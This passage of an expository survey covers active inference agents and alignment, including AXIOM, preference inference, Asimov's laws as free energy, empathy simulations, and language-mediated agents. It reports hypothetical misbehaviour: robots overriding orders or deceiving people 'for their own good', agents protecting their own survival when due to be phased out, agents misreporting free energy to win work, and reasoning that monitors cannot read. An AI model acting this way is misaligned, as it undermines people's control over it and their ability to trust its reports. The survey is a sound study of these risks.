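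Every object in Gameworld is a plain shape in a single colour. VERSES explained that Gameworld replaces the accidental quirks of Atari games with designed regularities that match intuitions about physics and cause and effect. This is a reasonable way to test whether built-in assumptions speed up learning, but it also means that the people who chose the assumptions designed a world in which those assumptions hold. When they added more knowledge by manually setting how close two objects must be to interact, the average score rose in nine of the ten games.

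In a press release, VERSES (2025) called the games an "Atari Challenge", though AXIOM did not play any Atari games in the paper. The company also said that AXIOM was up to 60% better than DreamerV3 in a benchmark that a third party had validated. A consultancy, Soothsayer Analytics (2025), wrote a validation report on the same ten games, and VERSES published it on its own site. That is weaker evidence than a replication by researchers who picked their own games. VERSES has since ended its AI work and is unlikely to sponsor one, but its researchers released the code, so others can try.

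Later work has treated AXIOM as a useful but limited example. *Natural Building Blocks for Structured World Models* (2025) describes it as relying on sparse interactions and piecewise linear motion "of the kind found in arcade game environments". *Schema-based active inference supports rapid generalization of experience and frontal cortical coding of abstract structure* (2026) describes an agent that grows its model in a similar way, keeping a set of maps and adding a new one when none of them explains its observations well.

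### Outside the arcade

Photographs are the next step up in difficulty from games. *Object-Centric World Models Meet Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026), which uses neural networks to find objects, reports that most leading methods still struggle to divide complex, realistic scenes into separate objects, and calls this a major barrier to real-world use. It is hard to decide whether a sleeve, a shadow or a reflection in a window should count as an object. If AXIOM's slot model divided such a scene badly, the mistake would affect every rule built on those objects.

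AXIOM's design suits language much less well. On a page of text, it would find dark blobs that do not move, and it learns motion rules only from objects it classifies as moving. "The patient may eat" and "the patient may not eat" would differ by only a few blobs, despite their opposite meanings. A designer could supply words instead of pixels, but would then have to replace position, speed and colour with features that capture meaning, and no short, agreed list of those features exists.

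Social situations often depend on things that can't be seen, such as what someone intends or has promised. AXIOM's recurrent model also considers only the nearest object within a set distance, so it could not represent a person reacting to somebody across the room. The agent's aims were clear in Gameworld because each game awarded points, but an open-ended task such as helping to run a household has no score.

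Heins and colleagues acknowledge that they built in the assumptions about objects and did not let the agent discover them. They hope that future versions will infer such assumptions from data and so handle games like those on the Atari or Minecraft. This could make the model harder to interpret, because the parts of AXIOM that are easiest to read are the ones its designers specified. If a later version learned its own basic features, people would have to work out what those were, as they already do for its types. Proponents could reply that the pressure towards simple models would lead to familiar concepts. AXIOM offers some support for this, since in *Explode* it learned separate types for the player, the bomber and the bomb, although it was given colour and size as features.

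Active inference is not the only way to learn a model that people can read. In *Tycho* (2026), a language model plays unfamiliar games on a 64-by-64 grid, and a separate call to a model writes a program that predicts how the game works. The program is revised when a prediction fails. This method needs neither free energy nor a fixed list of features, and a person can read the program and run it to check its predictions. However, the program's variable names are a language model's guesses about the game, and the language model that picks the moves remains opaque.

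## Inferring human preferences: the plan for aligned structure-learning agents

AXIOM took its aims from a game's scoring, and the delivery robot took them from a table that a designer filled in. A machine that helps run a household has neither, because nobody has written down everything the household wants. In their 2024 roadmap *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents*, revised in 2025, Da Costa and colleagues propose that the machine should infer people's preferences. It would learn a model of the world that includes other people and the models they hold, then act to fulfil the preferences it inferred.

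### Preferences inside a model of the world

In active inference, an agent's preferences are probabilities in its generative model, so Da Costa and colleagues reason that anyone who learns the model also learns the preferences. A machine would observe what a person sees and does, assume that the person acts to minimise expected free energy or some other objective, and infer a model that would have produced those actions.

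To infer a person's preferences from their behaviour, the machine has to work out which variables the person's model contains, how they influence each other, how strong the influences are and what the person currently believes. This is a structure learning problem because the machine must learn the model's form as well as its numerical values. For example, a household robot might have to discover that a family treats Sundays differently before it could estimate how much they value a quiet Sunday. It would compare candidate models by their log evidence, which equals accuracy minus complexity, so it would favour a more detailed model of the family only if the improvement in explaining their behaviour outweighed the added complexity.

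Researchers in computational psychiatry already do something similar when they pick, from several candidate models, the one that best explains a patient's choices, though they usually write the candidates themselves. A machine could also assume that the other agent has the same model as its own, which makes the inference much easier but is a poor assumption when that agent is human. The roadmap needs machines that can represent people whose models differ from theirs, and Da Costa and colleagues write that this capability "remains to be developed". They also call the choice of the right kind of generative model an open problem. They cite AXIOM as evidence that parts of the roadmap work, but AXIOM cannot represent another agent's beliefs. They offer their ideas on alignment as a way of thinking about the problem, not as a solution to implement.

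The roadmap defines a person's well-being at time t as

well-being(t) = ln P(d) = −harm(t)

where P is the person's own generative model and d is the data available to the person at that time. Well-being is the log evidence for the person's model, and harm is the surprise of what happens to them. If a woman's model gives a warm bedroom a probability of 90%, a warm night does her 0.11 nats of harm and a cold one 2.30. Being *aligned* with her means having high evidence under her model, which describes how things should ideally behave from her point of view. A rock lying still can meet this standard without being any help, as Da Costa and colleagues point out, so a useful machine needs a more specific objective.

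The definition also needs to specify a period over which to count harm. The probability of a discrete observation cannot exceed one, so each further observation lowers ln P(d) or leaves it unchanged. If d covers a person's whole history, a long and happy life contains more harm under this definition than a short one.

### Caution and questions

Earlier sections tested the claim that minimising risk makes an agent cautious. According to the roadmap, such an agent would also ask questions. In an unfamiliar setting, its score at first depends mostly on reducing uncertainty, so it explores until it can judge its risks accurately. When it is uncertain about a person, it can reduce that uncertainty by asking them. Da Costa and colleagues give the example of an assistant that asks a user to clarify a request before acting on it.

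Suppose a user tells an assistant to book a table at "the usual place", and the assistant considers two restaurants equally likely. It expects a clear answer to provide 0.69 nats of information. If it is already 99% sure of one restaurant, the expected gain falls to 0.06 nats, which even a slight reluctance to interrupt the user would outweigh. The expected gain is the same whether or not the assistant's confidence is justified. If the user means a third restaurant that the assistant's model does not contain, the assistant may never ask about it. An agent that asks when it is uncertain is therefore dangerous when it is confident and wrong.

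### Asimov's laws as a free energy

As an example of a specific objective, Da Costa and colleagues mathematically sketch the Three Laws of Robotics from Isaac Asimov's *I, Robot* (1950). The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. The Second requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the First, and the Third requires it to protect its own existence unless that conflicts with the other two. They do not present the laws as a practical solution, and they note that Asimov used them to explore how simple rules fail.

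For the First Law, the sketch removes everything from the expected free energy except one person's harm:

G(a) = D_KL[P(harm | a) ‖ P(harm | C)] + E[−ln P(o | harm)]

The first term compares the harm that the robot predicts after action a with a preferred distribution over harm. The roadmap suggests a distribution that decays exponentially as harm increases, or one with a soft threshold. The second term is the ambiguity of the robot's observations about the person's harm.

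A small example shows the side effects of the exponential version. Suppose harm comes in whole nats, each additional nat makes an outcome 2.7 times less preferred, and ambiguity is the same for every plan.

| Harm the robot predicts | Average harm | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| None, for certain | 0 | 0.46 |
| None 63% of the time, 1 nat 23%, 2 nats 9%, and so on | 0.58 | 0 |
| Exactly 1 nat | 1 | 1.46 |
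| None 99% of the time, 100 nats 1% | 1 | 1.40 |

The robot would choose the plan that harms the person more than a third of the time over the harmless plan, because the harmful one reproduces the preferred distribution exactly. The delivery robot broke parcels for the same reason. A steeper preference almost eliminates the gap between those two plans, but the robot would still slightly prefer a 1% chance of catastrophe to a certain small harm, as the last two rows show. The logarithm of an exponential falls in a straight line, so the robot weighs harm only by its average, apart from a small bonus for unpredictability. To make the robot especially averse to catastrophes, a designer would need a distribution that falls off faster than an exponential.

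The ambiguity term favours situations in which the robot's observations clearly reveal how the person is doing. The robot could get such observations by asking about the person's health or by putting a camera in their bedroom. Only the person's dislike of being watched would count against the camera, and only if the robot's model of the person included that dislike.

Da Costa and colleagues point out a problem with their own plan. The robot bases its forecasts on the person's model, so it looks only as far ahead as it thinks the person does, but people might want protection from dangers they cannot foresee. The researchers expect the problem to ease when a robot serves several people, because it would then plan as far ahead as the most far-sighted of them.

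With several people, though, the robot needs a joint preference over everyone's harm. The roadmap's example treats each person equally and independently, but leaves the right choice open as a complex ethical and societal question. With exponential preferences, equal treatment means adding up the nats, so 100 nats for one person count the same as 1 nat each for a hundred people. Adding them up also favours people who are used to having more. Suppose one person's model gives a hot dinner a probability of 99%, while another person's, after years of going without, gives it 50%. Missing dinner causes the first person 4.6 nats of harm, while the second suffers 0.69 nats with or without it. A robot with one spare dinner can therefore reduce the total harm only by giving it to the first person.

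The other two laws are supposed to emerge through learning. In the sketch, the remaining variables return with flat preferences, so the robot starts out indifferent to them and acquires preferences from experience. Since disobedience surprises people, and surprise counts as harm, the robot would learn to obey. It might also learn to protect itself, because a robot that no longer exists cannot prevent harm.

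Agents that learn their preferences from experience can learn the wrong ones. *Active Inference*, a 2019 comparison of the framework with reinforcement learning, removed the preferences of agents in a simulated frozen lake game and let them learn new ones. The usual aim of the game is to reach a frisbee without falling into a hole, but the agents could learn to seek either the frisbee or the holes. Asimov's robot would have some protection because it would learn under the First Law, a constraint those agents lacked, but the extent of that protection would depend on how harm is defined.

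In this version, the First Law would also lead the robot to do what it believes benefits people, even when they explicitly order otherwise. Da Costa and colleagues therefore say that the robot's ability to intervene should stay limited until it understands better than people do what benefits them. They propose no test for when it has reached that point. They also concede that a benevolent agent may deceive people for their own good, and that an agent could use a good model of someone's mind to manipulate them.

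They suggest two ways to go beyond the sketch. One is to count the well-being of every organism in the robot's surroundings, not only humans. The other is to drop the requirement that the robot model anyone's mind. Gut bacteria are broadly aligned with their host without any theory of what the host thinks. Researchers could therefore look for *free-energy equilibria*, patterns of interaction in which each member of a group does as well as it can by its own model, and build agents that move a group towards one. A free-energy equilibrium extends the Nash equilibrium of game theory, in which nobody gains by changing strategy alone, to agents with limited rationality.

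### Expecting the worst

The plan depends on defining harm as surprise. A hotel cleaner whose manager insults her nine days out of ten has learned to expect the insults but does not want them. Given her expectations, her surprise is 0.11 nats on a day with an insult and 2.30 nats on a day without one, so a robot that took the definition literally would arrange for her to be insulted.

Proponents can answer that a generative model contains preferences as well as forecasts, and that an insult scores badly against the cleaner's preferences. This preserves the definition but contradicts the claim that learning someone's expectations reveals what they want. The robot would have to separate forecasts from preferences in a mind where neither is labelled.

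They could also answer that people have deeper expectations, such as a body that is not in distress, and that an insult violates those. The robot's preference then depends on how strong those expectations are. Suppose an insult always causes distress and she has a separate, built-in expectation of calm. If that expectation is 95%, her total surprise is 3.10 nats on a day with an insult and 2.35 on a day without one, so the robot prefers no insult. If it is 85%, the totals are 2.00 and 2.47, and the robot again prefers the insult.

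Making someone's life more predictable also raises the evidence for their model. A man who eats one of four breakfasts at random, and expects each a quarter of the time, has 1.39 nats of surprise every morning. If his robot serves porridge every morning until he expects it with 97% probability, his daily surprise falls to 0.03 nats. Proponents would reply that people are curious and expect variety, so a monotonous life would surprise them. This protects the variety a person already expects, as long as the robot cannot gradually train them to expect less.

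The robot might also find it easier to change expectations than to meet them. For example, an elderly father thinks there is a 90% chance that his daughter will visit each week, but she comes only half the time.

| What the robot does | His average surprise per week |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.20 nats |
| Arranges lifts, so that she comes nine weeks in ten | 0.33 nats |
| Puts her off until he is 99% sure that nobody will come | 0.01 nats |

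The loneliest outcome scores best, but a designer could rule it out by measuring harm against the father's present model instead of his future one. However, people also change their expectations for good reasons, such as when they recover from an addiction or learn to enjoy a new kind of music, and this measure would count those changes as harm.

Some active inference researchers have a richer idea of well-being. Da Costa and colleagues call their definition fairly established and cite *Playfulness and the meaningful life* by Kiverstein and Miller (2023) among its sources. That paper distinguishes life satisfaction from momentary pleasure and says that the two sometimes conflict, which cannot be represented by a single number. *A Bayesian framework for happiness, health, and psychological well-being* treats health partly as the capacity to revise one's own norms. On that view, the father's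 well-being would depend on whether he changed his expectations himself or the robot wore them down, even though the log evidence is the same in both cases.

### What behaviour leaves open

Even with a better definition, the machine would still have to find out what people prefer. Inverse reinforcement learning is the task of working out a reward function from observed behaviour. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) characterised the set of all reward functions for which a given way of behaving is optimal. The set is never small, and it always includes a reward of zero for everything, because every way of behaving is optimal under that reward.

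More observation removes some of the ambiguity. A man who always carries an umbrella may think rain very likely and mind it a little, or think it unlikely and mind it a lot. A 90% chance of a loss of 1 and a 10% chance of a loss of 9 give him the same reason to carry it. Someone who watches him on a day with a reliable forecast of sunshine can tell these explanations apart. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Amin and Singh let the learner choose new environments in which to watch a person, so it can pick informative ones. An assistant can get similar information by asking a well-chosen question.

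Inferring preferences from behaviour works if the person chooses optimally. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that it fails when people make systematic mistakes. They describe a person by a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes all the person's reasoning and biases. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, p(R). A man who smokes every evening may enjoy smoking and plan well, want to stop and plan badly, or want nothing and follow a fixed habit. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward.

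The usual remedy is to prefer the simplest explanation, which Armstrong and Mindermann define as the one that the shortest computer program can describe. They argue that this makes matters worse, because a sensible account of a human needs a long list of biases as well as a reward function. It is shorter to describe a person who has no preferences and behaves as observed, or one who greedily collects a reward for doing exactly what they do anyway. Putting a minus sign in front of both the reward and the planner also reverses any account, giving a person who wants the opposite of what they seem to want and is systematically bad at getting it. This reversed account predicts the same behaviour and is barely longer, but a machine that adopted it would work against everything the person cared about.

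Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that the argument depends on a reasonable choice of programming language, and they call these results semi-formal. They conclude that a learner needs *normative assumptions*, assumptions about people's preferences or reasoning that nobody can deduce from observation alone.

Structure learning does not exempt the roadmap from this result. Log evidence increases with accuracy and decreases with complexity, and all the rival accounts of the smoker are equally accurate. The proof does not carry over exactly, because log evidence measures complexity as the distance between the agent's beliefs before and after seeing the data, not as the length of a program. But the choice between equally accurate accounts still depends on the prior over models, which somebody has to supply.

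The roadmap avoids this problem by having the machine assume that people minimise expected free energy. This rules out the reversed planner, because no such person systematically picks the worst plan. It is the kind of normative assumption the proof requires, but it is loose because active inference can describe so many kinds of behaviour. A machine that watched a gambler lose his savings could conclude that he overestimates his luck or that he prefers losing. Da Costa and colleagues also want to build in core knowledge, the basic understanding of objects and other agents that psychologists find in infants, which would sensibly narrow the possibilities.

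Asking the gambler would help in practice but does not settle the matter in principle, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume the learner knows exactly how the person acts in every situation, and answering a question is one more action. The answer "I want to stop" reveals a preference only if people tend to mean what they say. People make such assumptions about each other all the time, and Armstrong and Mindermann note that people often agree in their judgements of each other's irrationality. So the plan is feasible in principle, but someone has to choose the assumptions, and checking predictions of what people do would not reveal a mistake in them.

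Smaller studies work because their assumptions are safe. *Prior Preference Learning from Experts* (2021) learns an active inference agent's preferences from demonstrations and performs about as well as a traditional inverse reinforcement learning method. Its demonstrators are experts, so the learner can assume their actions are good. *Active Inference with Reusable State-Dependent Value Profiles* (2025) describes behaviour with several preference tables that apply in different situations, and centres the preference scores so that adding a constant to all of them no longer gives a second solution. That ambiguity was harmless, because adding a constant doesn't change anyone's choices. The tests also used artificial data with known preferences, so the inferred preferences could be checked against the true ones, which is impossible with a real household.

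### Agreeing on the world

In the 2023 post *Goal alignment without alignment on epistemology, ethics, and science is futile*, Roman Leventov argues that an active inference agent's goals are only states it predicts as part of a plan, and that it may abandon them whenever it plans again. He therefore thinks alignment should focus on the generative models that produce the plans. He divides a model into methodology (how to reason, including about ethics), science (how the world changes) and facts (how the world is now). If humans and AIs agree on all three, he thinks they should arrive at the same predictions and plans, and their goals should align as a result. If they disagree on methodology and science, he expects any agreement on goals to break down.

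His example is an instruction to make people happy. Following it requires a theory of happiness, a way to tell whether people are happy, and a view on whether uploading everyone's mind would count. Two parties who agreed on the instruction but answered those questions differently could pursue quite different outcomes.

A commenter objected that agents can have identical models and still conflict. Two copies of an agent, in a place with enough resources for only one, share every belief and method of reasoning but have to compete. Each copy's plan ends with "I survive", and "I" refers to a different agent in each. Leventov accepted this as a valid caveat and said that his post should have taken more account of game theory.

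The objection is serious because many conflicts between people who understand each other well have this form. Two heirs can agree on the value of a house and on the law, and still both want it. Agreement on ethics could settle such cases if the shared ethics included a rule for who should give way, and Leventov does include ethics in methodology. But the solution would then depend on agreement about values, which alignment researchers do not know how to secure. The roadmap's example of gut bacteria counts against the other half of his thesis, since the bacteria serve their host reasonably well without sharing its epistemology or its science.

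His post is more convincing as a warning about instructions. If a machine and its user understand "happy" differently, a preference that both can read in table C will not resolve the difference.

### Simulated empathy

Two sets of simulations test whether an active inference agent that models another agent will treat it well. Pitliya, Çatal and colleagues (2025), in *Theory of Mind Using Active Inference*, a paper from VERSES, gave one agent separate beliefs about the world and about what another agent believes. Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs and goals to others. Before choosing a move, the agent predicts what the other will probably do and plans around it.

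In one task, two agents started at opposite corners of a three-by-three grid and had to swap places. If they moved into the same square, both got stuck for good. Two agents without theory of mind headed for the centre and collided. When one of them had theory of mind, it predicted the other's route and went around. In the other task, both agents knew of one apple. Without theory of mind, both went for it and one got nothing. An agent with theory of mind left that apple to the other agent and found another.

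Pitliya and colleagues told the agent what the other agent's goals were, so the simulations do not include the inference that the roadmap depends on. The agent also planned by its own preferences alone, and it avoided the collision because a collision would have stopped it from reaching its corner. If it could have safely pushed the other agent aside, nothing in its objective would have counted against doing so. Pitliya and colleagues also report no averages over repeated runs with different random seeds, which they acknowledge as a gap.

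Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, separate prediction from concern. Albarracin also led the 2023 proposal for self-explaining agents. Each agent in the newer study scores an action by

G_social = (1 − λ) × G_self + λ × G_other

where λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the partner's outcome counts. The agents played 100 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 and leaves the other with nothing. Some agents also learned about their partner as they played, by estimating how inclined it was to cooperate, how much it responded to their own moves, how consistent it was and how much it cared about them. The main comparison used 25 runs of each pairing.

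| Pairing | Result |
|---|---|
| Two agents with λ = 0 that do not learn about their partner | Both defected in every round |
| Two agents with λ = 0 that learn about their partner | Both defected in 96% of rounds and practically never both cooperated |
| Two agents with λ = 0.6 that learn about their partner | Both cooperated in 95% of rounds |
| An agent with λ = 0.6 against either agent with λ = 0 | The first cooperated, the other defected, and the first earned 4.99 points less per round |

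Understanding the partner did not make the agent care about it. This supports the roadmap's warning that empathy, in the sense of modelling another's mind, does not guarantee benevolence. Albarracin and colleagues say that any design that keeps prediction separate from concern should give the same result, whether or not it uses active inference. Prediction did increase cooperation when the partner repaid good treatment. Against a partner that copied its previous move, an agent with λ = 0.3 cooperated 47% of the time when it looked one round ahead and 95% when it looked two rounds ahead.

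The caring agents were easy to exploit. In a separate test, one with λ = 0.6 predicted almost perfectly that its partner would always defect, and kept cooperating for no points. This follows from the payoffs. If the agent expects its partner to cooperate, cooperating scores better than defecting once λ exceeds 0.4. If it expects its partner to defect, the threshold is only 0.2, because the partner then gains 4 points from the agent's cooperation instead of 3, and the agent gives up 1 instead of 2. An agent with λ = 0.3 that looks only one round ahead would therefore lean towards cooperating when it expects its partner to defect and defecting when it expects its partner to cooperate. The measured thresholds are less certain. For what appears to be the same pairing, with λ at 0.2 and 0.7 and no learning, the paper gives mutual cooperation as 49% in one place and under 2% in another.

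As a remedy, Albarracin and colleagues suggest making an agent's concern depend on how much its partner seems to care in return, but they have not implemented this. In a machine meant to serve people, the change would cause a new problem, because the machine would care less about anyone who treated it badly or whom it misread as uncaring.

The designers set λ by hand, like the delivery robot's 0.02, and gave each agent the table of points, so no agent had to discover what its partner valued. Each agent also has a table C of preferences over the four outcomes of a round, but in these experiments a separate module chose the actions directly from the points. C had no effect on the agents' choices, so a reader could not rely on it to find out what they were pursuing.

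## Beliefs and goals in plain language: an agent built on language models

The designer of the delivery robot could read 0.02 in table C and still not know which route the robot would take. In *A Framework for Inherently Safer AGI through Language-Mediated Active Inference*, Bo Wen (2025) argues that in complex settings the numeric tables of standard active inference are no more transparent than the weights of a neural network. He proposes keeping the four parts of the model but writing them as ordinary sentences, which a large language model reasons with. These sentences are the agent's beliefs and goals, whereas in the 2023 proposal a language model only put a numeric agent's reasons into words for its users.

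The criticism is partly right, since nobody could read the kitchen robot's unfactored table B. Tables become harder to use as they grow, but each entry still has a fixed meaning, the probability of one thing given another. A single weight in a network usually has no such meaning.

### The four parts as sentences

Wen takes his examples from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles that François Chollet published in 2019. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, each showing a pattern before and after a transformation, and must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. An agent for these puzzles might hold the following sentences. The one for D is Wen's and the others are invented.

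| Part | In words |
|---|---|
| A, what the agent would observe | "If the rule is a rotation, every shape keeps its size and colour." |
| B, what an action does | "A quarter turn clockwise moves the top row to the right-hand column." |
| C, what the agent prefers | "Find one simple rule that explains all the example pairs." |
| D, what the agent believes at the start | "All transformations preserve object count." |

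If predictions keep failing, the system might replace the last sentence with "Some operations may merge or split objects". A reader can compare the two sentences and see what changed, whereas the same revision in a numeric model would alter many entries. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes reasoning in natural language as in a sense "pre-interpreted", because it already consists of claims that people understand. AXIOM's numbered object types were not pre-interpreted in this way.

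Sentences can also cover outcomes that the designer forgot to create a state for. The delivery robot had no state for an injured child, so no number in C could make it avoid injuring one. An agent told to deliver parcels without hurting anyone doesn't need that state, because its language model has learned from text what hurts children. This is an advantage of Wen's design over the tables, but the agent relies on knowledge in the language model's weights, where nobody can inspect it.

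Trade-offs end up in the weights too. The designer's table and the colleague's table sent the robot down different routes, yet "deliver parcels intact and rarely break one" describes both. If the language model is given that sentence, the model's weights then determine how many failed deliveries a broken parcel is worth, and nobody has written down how they should. The designer could add a figure, but would again face the difficulty of choosing it.

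### Reasoning about free energy

A language model cannot put sentences into the formulas for free energy, so Wen has it reason about free energy in words. To choose a plan, the model uses two equivalent versions of the expected free energy G. In one, it considers how much each plan would teach the agent and how well the likely results fit the agent's goals, and in the other it considers ambiguity and risk. It ranks the plans under each version, then compares the rankings in writing until it has reconciled them. Agents also estimate variational free energy, the score for beliefs about what they have already observed, from two perspectives and try to reach a consensus.

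The estimate then determines how much effort the agent puts in. If a vision model and a short program read the same puzzle grid differently, free energy is high and the agent investigates, perhaps by sampling both again or adding a third way of reading the grid. If the readings agree, it continues with its current beliefs. Wen also expects agents to learn when to give up. In his example, an agent notes that it has spent fifteen minutes and a million tokens on a puzzle without solving it, and moves to the next one.

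The two versions of G always agree when calculated with exact numbers. When the heater considers heating after a "cold" reading, the expected surprise of the outcomes under C is 0.46 nats, and subtracting the information gain of 0.10 gives 0.36. Adding the risk of 0.02 to the ambiguity of 0.34 gives the same total. A mismatch would reveal an arithmetic mistake, but a match doesn't show that the tables are right. The totals would still agree if the thermometer hung beside the oven and the tables didn't account for the oven's heat.

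Agreement between two verbal estimates is even weaker evidence, because the same language model produces both. It can make the same mistake twice, and it can always make the estimates agree by adjusting whichever is easier to change.

### Goals handed down a hierarchy

Wen's system consists of many agents arranged in levels, with people at the top. Each agent has a *Markov blanket*, which in this literature means a boundary through which all influence between a system and its surroundings has to pass. Lower agents report prediction errors to higher ones, which send preferences down. The higher agent attaches a precision to each preference. A precise preference works like a firm order, while an imprecise one leaves the lower agent some room to respond to new evidence. Before the system starts, its designers write safety constraints into the agents' prompts, and the system may not change these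 constraints.

An agent that receives a task can do it alone, pass it to an agent it has worked with before, or advertise it to specialists. If its planning stalls, it can create specialists of its own. Wen's example is a parent agent for "General pattern transformation" that creates child agents for symmetry, colour mapping and shape composition.

He expects this structure to make the system safer. An error cannot leave a lower agent's boundary unless a higher agent approves, several agents can check a critical decision, and inherited preferences stay consistent with the values of the people at the top. All of this depends on language models reliably giving approval, checking decisions and passing on preferences. If three checkers each make a mistake in 10% of cases and their mistakes are independent, all three are wrong in 0.1% of cases. If they run on the same language model and share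 its blind spots, the figure could be as high as 10%.

Preferences can also come from sources other than people. Wen writes that agents either receive them from above or learn them from the environment "through evolution". When prediction errors persist, a high-level agent creates new agents with different preferences and initial beliefs. This is a sensible way to get past a hard puzzle, but it lets the system write new goals for its own parts, so somebody would have to check that those goals still fit the ones at the top. Wen's slowest form of learning retrains the language model itself, which could change how an agent interprets a constraint even though the constraint's wording stays the same.

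### Planned tests and conceded risks

Wen calls the work conceptual and ran no experiment. He proposes to extend ARC with three measures: how well agents respond to human correction during a task, how far their preferences drift from the original constraints under pressure to perform, and how human-like their written reasoning is. He calls the last an interpretability score, but human-like reasoning may not reflect how the agent chose its plan. A more informative test would be to change one belief sentence and see whether the plan changes accordingly.

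Wen acknowledges that reasoning in words may take so much computation that it cancels the safety benefits, and that it makes errors harder to trace. He also notes that research on how language models work challenges his assumption that natural language makes them transparent. An evolving system could find dangerous ways to improve, and a large hierarchy could become hard to coordinate. Readable beliefs would also help attackers, so Wen suggests access controls and encryption, which would have to leave the beliefs readable to the people responsible for oversight.

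He also expects agents to acquire instrumental goals, which are useful for almost any end. Agents may form coalitions, use their reputations to bargain for resources, and protect their own stability. In one of his examples, an agent whose colour model has a 12% error recommends only gradual updates to preserve its 92% accuracy at detecting shapes. Wen wants researchers to watch for survival strategies in obsolete agents that are due to be phased out. As a safeguard, he requires agents to state any instrumental goal in plain language as an extension of their preferences in C, which works only if they write down the goals they act on.

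### Whether the written beliefs drive behaviour

Wen raises a similar doubt about Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a language model to follow a list of written principles. He warns that such a model may learn to produce safe-sounding text unconnected to what it does, and claims that active inference offers stronger guarantees. But a language model also reads and writes every belief in his own design, so the warning applies there as well.

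Most of the evidence concerns *chain of thought*, the reasoning that a language model writes out before it answers. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports that models trained to reason at length describe their reasoning more faithfully than other models do, but not completely faithfully. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared the written reasoning of two large models with signals inside the networks. On easy questions that mostly tested recall, the researchers could read the final answer from the internal signals long before the text revealed it. On hard science questions, the written reasoning was more genuine. When a model changed course in its text, there also tended to be a real shift inside it. A puzzle agent's account might therefore be most reliable on the puzzles that are hard for it.

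*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies a setting similar to those used to test active inference agents. A small language model, gpt-oss-20b, had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal in a nine-by-nine grid. The researchers interrupted its reasoning at many points and forced it to choose a move. The forced choice typically settled about halfway through the reasoning. In the 753 decisions where the reasoning stated a choice, the forced choice nearly always settled before that statement, by a median of 523 tokens. The paper also describes three moves into a wall where the model, when asked separately, correctly reported that the way was blocked.

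Their other results give Wen more support. When the researchers gave the model a passage of reasoning from a different decision, its forced choice followed that passage. Direct changes to the network's internal state had much less effect. Written reasoning also brought the model's moves closer to those favoured by its estimated beliefs and preferences. These estimates are rough, since the inferred preferences predicted only 45% of moves after reasoning, compared with 25% for guessing among four directions. Still, the experiment suggests that the text in a language model's context influences its decisions, even if that text is not a full record of how it decides.

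Wen's agents would act on beliefs other agents gave them, which may be harder than acting on their own beliefs. *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* (2025) had language models play characters in an economic game about trust. The characters' behaviour systematically failed to match both the beliefs the models had stated and those the researchers had imposed on them.

Capable models do better on a simpler test. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested whether a single number, read as a degree of belief, can account for a model's answers to many prompts. They used 500 cases in each of three fields: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. They asked each model sixteen questions about each case, some about probabilities and some about decisions. They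 then inferred the number from one group of answers and used it to predict the other. For the most capable models, the predictions put 80% to 95% of pairs of cases in the right order, compared with 50% by chance. Weaker models did much worse. The probabilities capable models stated outright were also fairly good measures of the inferred belief.

So a strong model that writes "probably a rotation, 80%" may well act as if it believed that. But Smolin and Wilder tested one yes-or-no unknown at a time, while Wen's agents would hold many sentences about how a whole environment works. Smolin and Wilder also found that a model's beliefs change meaningfully as it reasons, so a belief sentence written at the start of a task could be out of date when the agent acts.

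An overseer also needs to know whether the text leaves anything out. *Lie to Me* (2026) separates faithfulness from *monitorability* and cites work in which models appeared faithful but were hard to monitor because they omitted key factors from their reasoning. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor through its written reasoning than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI calls the decrease "substantial" in the model's safety card, as quoted by Gizmodo. OpenAI bases the finding largely on adversarial tests and rates Astra as better aligned than Sol overall, but concludes that auditors need methods that go beyond reading the chain of thought.

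Wen's framework can run on different language models, so its transparency depends on which one a developer chooses. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts were alarmed by Astra's looped Transformers, a design that reuses parts of the network for further processing before producing the next word. They feared that other companies would copy the technique and extend it until people could no longer read a model's reasoning steps. Even then, people could still read the belief sentences that Wen's agents pass to one another, but not the reasoning that connects one sentence to the next.

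When an agent has numeric beliefs, an auditor can compare its words with them, as Raval and colleagues could. Wen's agents have no record besides their sentences, so an auditor can check those only against the agents' behaviour.

### What remains of the mathematics

Wen expects active inference to offer stronger guarantees than written principles because it rests on variational mathematics. The main guarantee is that variational free energy never falls below the surprise of the observation. This holds only if the probabilities in the agent's belief add up to 100%, and nothing ensures that the probabilities a language model states will do so.

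Suppose a language model ran the heater and, after a "cold" reading, wrote that the room was cold with 60% probability and warm with 20%. Putting these figures into the formula gives a free energy of 0.52 nats, but a true free energy cannot be lower than the surprise of the reading, which is 0.80 nats. An agent that took the lowest score would prefer this incoherent statement, whose probabilities add up to only 80%, to the correct belief, which scores 0.80. A program could rescale the figures to 75% and 25%, which score 0.87, and the bound would hold again. But the program would then be doing the mathematics, and if the language model wrote only that the room was "very likely cold", there would be no numbers to rescale.

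The problem becomes worse when free energy is used to measure performance. In Wen's hierarchy, higher agents may prefer subcontractors with a history of low free energy, and agents use that record to bargain for resources. Each agent estimates its own free energy in words, so an agent that consistently underestimated its surprise would win more work.

Dutta, Ramachandran and Sra (2026), in *Active Inference as Context Acquisition for AI Agents*, show what it takes to keep the guarantees. Their agents decide whether to ask a question before acting, and the researchers prove that a question is worth asking exactly when

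I > λ × c

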